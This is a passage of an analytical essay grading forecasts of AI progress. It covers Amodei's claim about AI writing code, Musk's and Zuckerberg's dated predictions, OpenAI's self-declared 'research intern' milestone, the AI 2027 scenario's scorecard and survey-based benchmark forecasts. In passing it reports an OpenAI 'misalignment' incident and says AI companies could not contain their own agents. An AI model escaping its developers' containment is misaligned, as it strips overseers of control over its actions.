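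Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they still could not do most of it. In 1957, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted, but it also disproved the view that a computer would never do it.

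Simon's and Good's failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident dates in general. They are weaker evidence about Clark's or Kokotajlo's forecasts, because Simon and Good had no measured trend in AI capabilities to extrapolate.

### Amodei on the share of code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. Because he said "may", the second part does not count as a firm forecast. If it did, it would be wrong for the industry and probably for Anthropic.

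Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said his 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic's figure for May 2026, eight months after the deadline, was more than 80% of merged code. Both statements could be correct if he was counting code that never reached the shared codebase, or if "more than 80%" was a cautious minimum. Either way, he was right that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code.

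Amodei spoke of "the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, so his forecast is more naturally read as being about the whole industry. On that reading, it missed by a wide margin. Alphabet reported that AI wrote only about half of the code at Google around the end of 2025, and most software companies had less access to such tools and less practice with them than Google, which builds its own coding models.

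Amodei went on to say, in a part of the forecast that people often leave out when they quote it, that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected programmers to be more productive for a while before AI took over those tasks as well. He did not mean that AI could do a programmer's whole job once it wrote a high share of the code.

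### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. He proposed no test, but both forecasts would have failed any reasonable one. More than six months after the second deadline, OpenAI's agents still needed human help with over half of the four- to eight-hour research tasks they completed. In January 2026, Musk moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. Someone who keeps postponing the same forecast may eventually be right, but their dates don't help predict when.

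Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could effectively be "a sort of midlevel engineer". A midlevel engineer can write large changes to a program alone and work for days without supervision. By December, coding agents could do the first but could not be trusted to do the second. Because Zuckerberg said "effectively" and "a sort of", the forecast could be judged right or wrong, but his remark in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected suggests that it was wrong.

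Altman's June 2025 forecast is the only clear success by a lab leader in the table. He wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the non-sofic group, both found with AI in 2026, count as novel insights in any ordinary sense. But the forecast was easy to meet, because much smaller results would also have counted.

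### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Sam Altman said in a livestream that OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). He presented this as an internal goal and wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach it, so it is more of a dated target than a forecast.

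On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself.

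The description had also changed. In the spring, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. The September definition requires neither autonomy nor discoveries. OpenAI could probably have claimed the discoveries based on Astra's mathematics, but autonomy would have been much harder to claim, given how often people had to step in.

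The new definition is still a fair account of what an intern does, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor. The evidence is the larger problem. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and called its measurement efforts preliminary. Its figure for human intervention covers tasks of four to eight hours, whereas the definition is for tasks that take a few days. An outside group could settle whether the agents meet the definition by choosing a set of such tasks and grading the results.

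Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress the same weekend the company announced the milestone. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of "misalignment" only a day earlier. The warning and the admission make it less likely that OpenAI was simply boasting, but the company still had an interest in being seen to keep its schedule.

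### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, gives many specific numbers, which makes it easier to grade than any lab leader's forecast. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, so it was not quite a group forecast. He also says the details were meant to be as plausible as they could be in a scenario that specific. A long list of specific events is unlikely to come true in full, even if each is the best single guess.

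In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events moved relative to the scenario, rather than marking the predictions right or wrong. It puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

The choice of average matters a lot. The group averaged over categories of prediction, whereas averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group considers these figures worse measures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which had grown mostly as predicted. This reason is sensible, but a less careful group could have picked the more flattering number.

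Some of the individual results were:

- **Coding benchmark.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **Time horizon.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version of the group's forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published, which contained an error. Under a rule that goes by the original wording, the lower score counts.
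- **Money.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- **Competition.** The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months. The group now thinks the lead among the top American companies was two months at most.

Uplift scored worst. *AI 2027* came out before METR released its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, and its revised estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low score mostly reflects the lowered starting estimate, not slow growth since then.

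In August 2026, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but this is not directly comparable with its earlier estimate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, because they were old. It had also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it is the wrong way to judge how good the forecast was.

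In the same update, the group admits several misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes compute a national priority by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign of this. The scenario's leading company is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, whereas the real companies could not contain their own agents. The largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which had barely risen in the survey the group used.

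METR's report on Anthropic may soon improve the grade for *AI 2027*'s forecast of uplift. The scenario predicted that AI would make research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI is making Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast, then by Cotra's conversion the company's algorithms are already improving more than twice as fast, which TheZvi calls several months ahead of the scenario. With METR's lowest plausible figure, Anthropic would still be behind the scenario.

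When people judge a forecast before its date arrives, their verdict can change with the latest news. In August, Lifland said he was glad his own median forecast for a superhuman coder had been 2030 rather than December 2028, the date from the group's old model, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Three months later, he moved his forecast for an even more capable system to 2027.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public attention

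Lab leaders have made too few checkable forecasts about benchmarks to show whether they predict benchmarks better than effects in the wider world. A survey of 421 people offers a better test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' forecasts, made around the end of 2024, with the results a year later. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their outlook was close to that of the lab leaders, but they did not have the same access to information.

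The last column compares the actual gain with the gain the median forecaster expected. A value of 1 means the forecast was exactly right.

| Question | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
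| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Their worst benchmark error was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

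The respondents did much worse at forecasting the wider world, and their errors went in both directions. Revenue was nearly twice what they predicted, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. But even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents assumed, the forecast would have been only $19 billion. They expected too much change in public concern, which hardly moved.

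Other forecasts also overestimated some developments and underestimated others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra scored her answers to the survey and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027* was slightly low on revenue and far too high on public attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the errors in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. American limits on chip exports and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

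At least one forecast was an exception. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), even the most generous count in March 2026 was only about $60 billion.

The idea that insiders predict AI's abilities well and its effects badly is half right. They have tended to overestimate how soon other people would notice AI or reorganise around it, and to underestimate how much customers would pay for it. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern, since it was close to right inside his company and far off outside it. Insiders' record on abilities is the relevant part for RSI, because a laboratory can adopt its own tools without persuading anyone else. But none of the benchmark forecasts covered whether AI could do research unaided,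 and Epoch AI warns that a high score on RE-Bench does not imply that it can.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Some cautious forecasters have erred in the other direction, expecting too little of AI. In one case, experts forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark, but a model reached 33%. Epoch AI also cites a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with little training in biology.

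Cotra has twice underestimated the pace of AI progress. Her 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, but the true rate was closer to 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. She had relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy gains. In January 2026, she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Only a month later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). GPT-6 Astra has since reached a time horizon of about a working week on METR's newer tasks.

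Greenblatt revised his forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster. He had also thought that the time horizon on easily checked programming tasks that need few new ideas would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put it at about 20 times. These updates raised his probability that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

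His forecast of a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026 is less clearly wrong. TheZvi reports the numbers without the forecast's original wording, so they could describe the average for the year or the level at its end. METR's central estimate implies a speed-up of about 1.7-fold, well above his range, but the bottom of METR's range implies about 1.2-fold, which is within it.

Greenblatt also said in advance what would change his mind. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called it very unlikely that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as fast at everything. According to Todd, Greenblatt's own estimate of the productivity gain was a factor of around 1.6. He calculated that a true factor of four would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and said that believing it would shorten his median estimate of the time until fully automated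 coding from four years to about 1.3. METR's central estimate for October implies a factor of roughly four. He may still have been right about April, since the models improved in between.

Cotra and Greenblatt both take rapid automation seriously and work on its risks, so they are not sceptics in LeCun's sense. In the Epoch AI survey, people who expected human-level machines only after 2030 tended to give lower benchmark forecasts. Over the single year covered, they scored slightly better than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

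The best-known critics of language models have rarely given dates, so few of their forecasts can be checked. One exception is *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. Even then, people may disagree about what counts as "meaningfully", since Amodei already says that RSI is starting.

### Vague words and selective memory

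Vague wording makes forecasts hard to prove wrong, whether they come from lab leaders or their critics. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has not yet ended. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had to define the event more precisely before he could estimate its probability, which he put at about 6%. He gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted intermediate steps so that outsiders could see earlier whether the forecast was on track.

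Forecasts that people describe from memory are also hard to judge. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help write code. That would be an impressive success if he remembered it accurately. In a later interview with Patel, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With an allowance of two years, neither of Musk's forecasts in the table would have failed yet. Amodei also admitted that he might not have predicted the specific direction of code, the area in which his company has done best.

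Readers also remember forecasts selectively. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay became famous because so much of it came true, and far fewer people reread the forecasts from that year that failed. Musk's failed forecasts are better known than those of less famous executives. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*, so his praise of Kokotajlo, its lead author, is not independent.

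The record is also very short. Of the table's seven verdicts on lab leaders and their companies, only four are clear: one hit and three misses. A forecaster who is right half the time would get at most one of four forecasts right 31% of the time. Two of the misses are Musk's versions of a single claim, and without them one hit and one miss remain. These are far too few to tell whether Clark's 60% for 2028 should be accepted as stated.

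Forecasts with probabilities would build a record faster. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes Cotra's forecasts for that year in five fields, including mathematics and video games. In each field, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. If her probabilities are good, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. In August, she delegated much of the interim scoring to two AI models, so someone else should check the final result.
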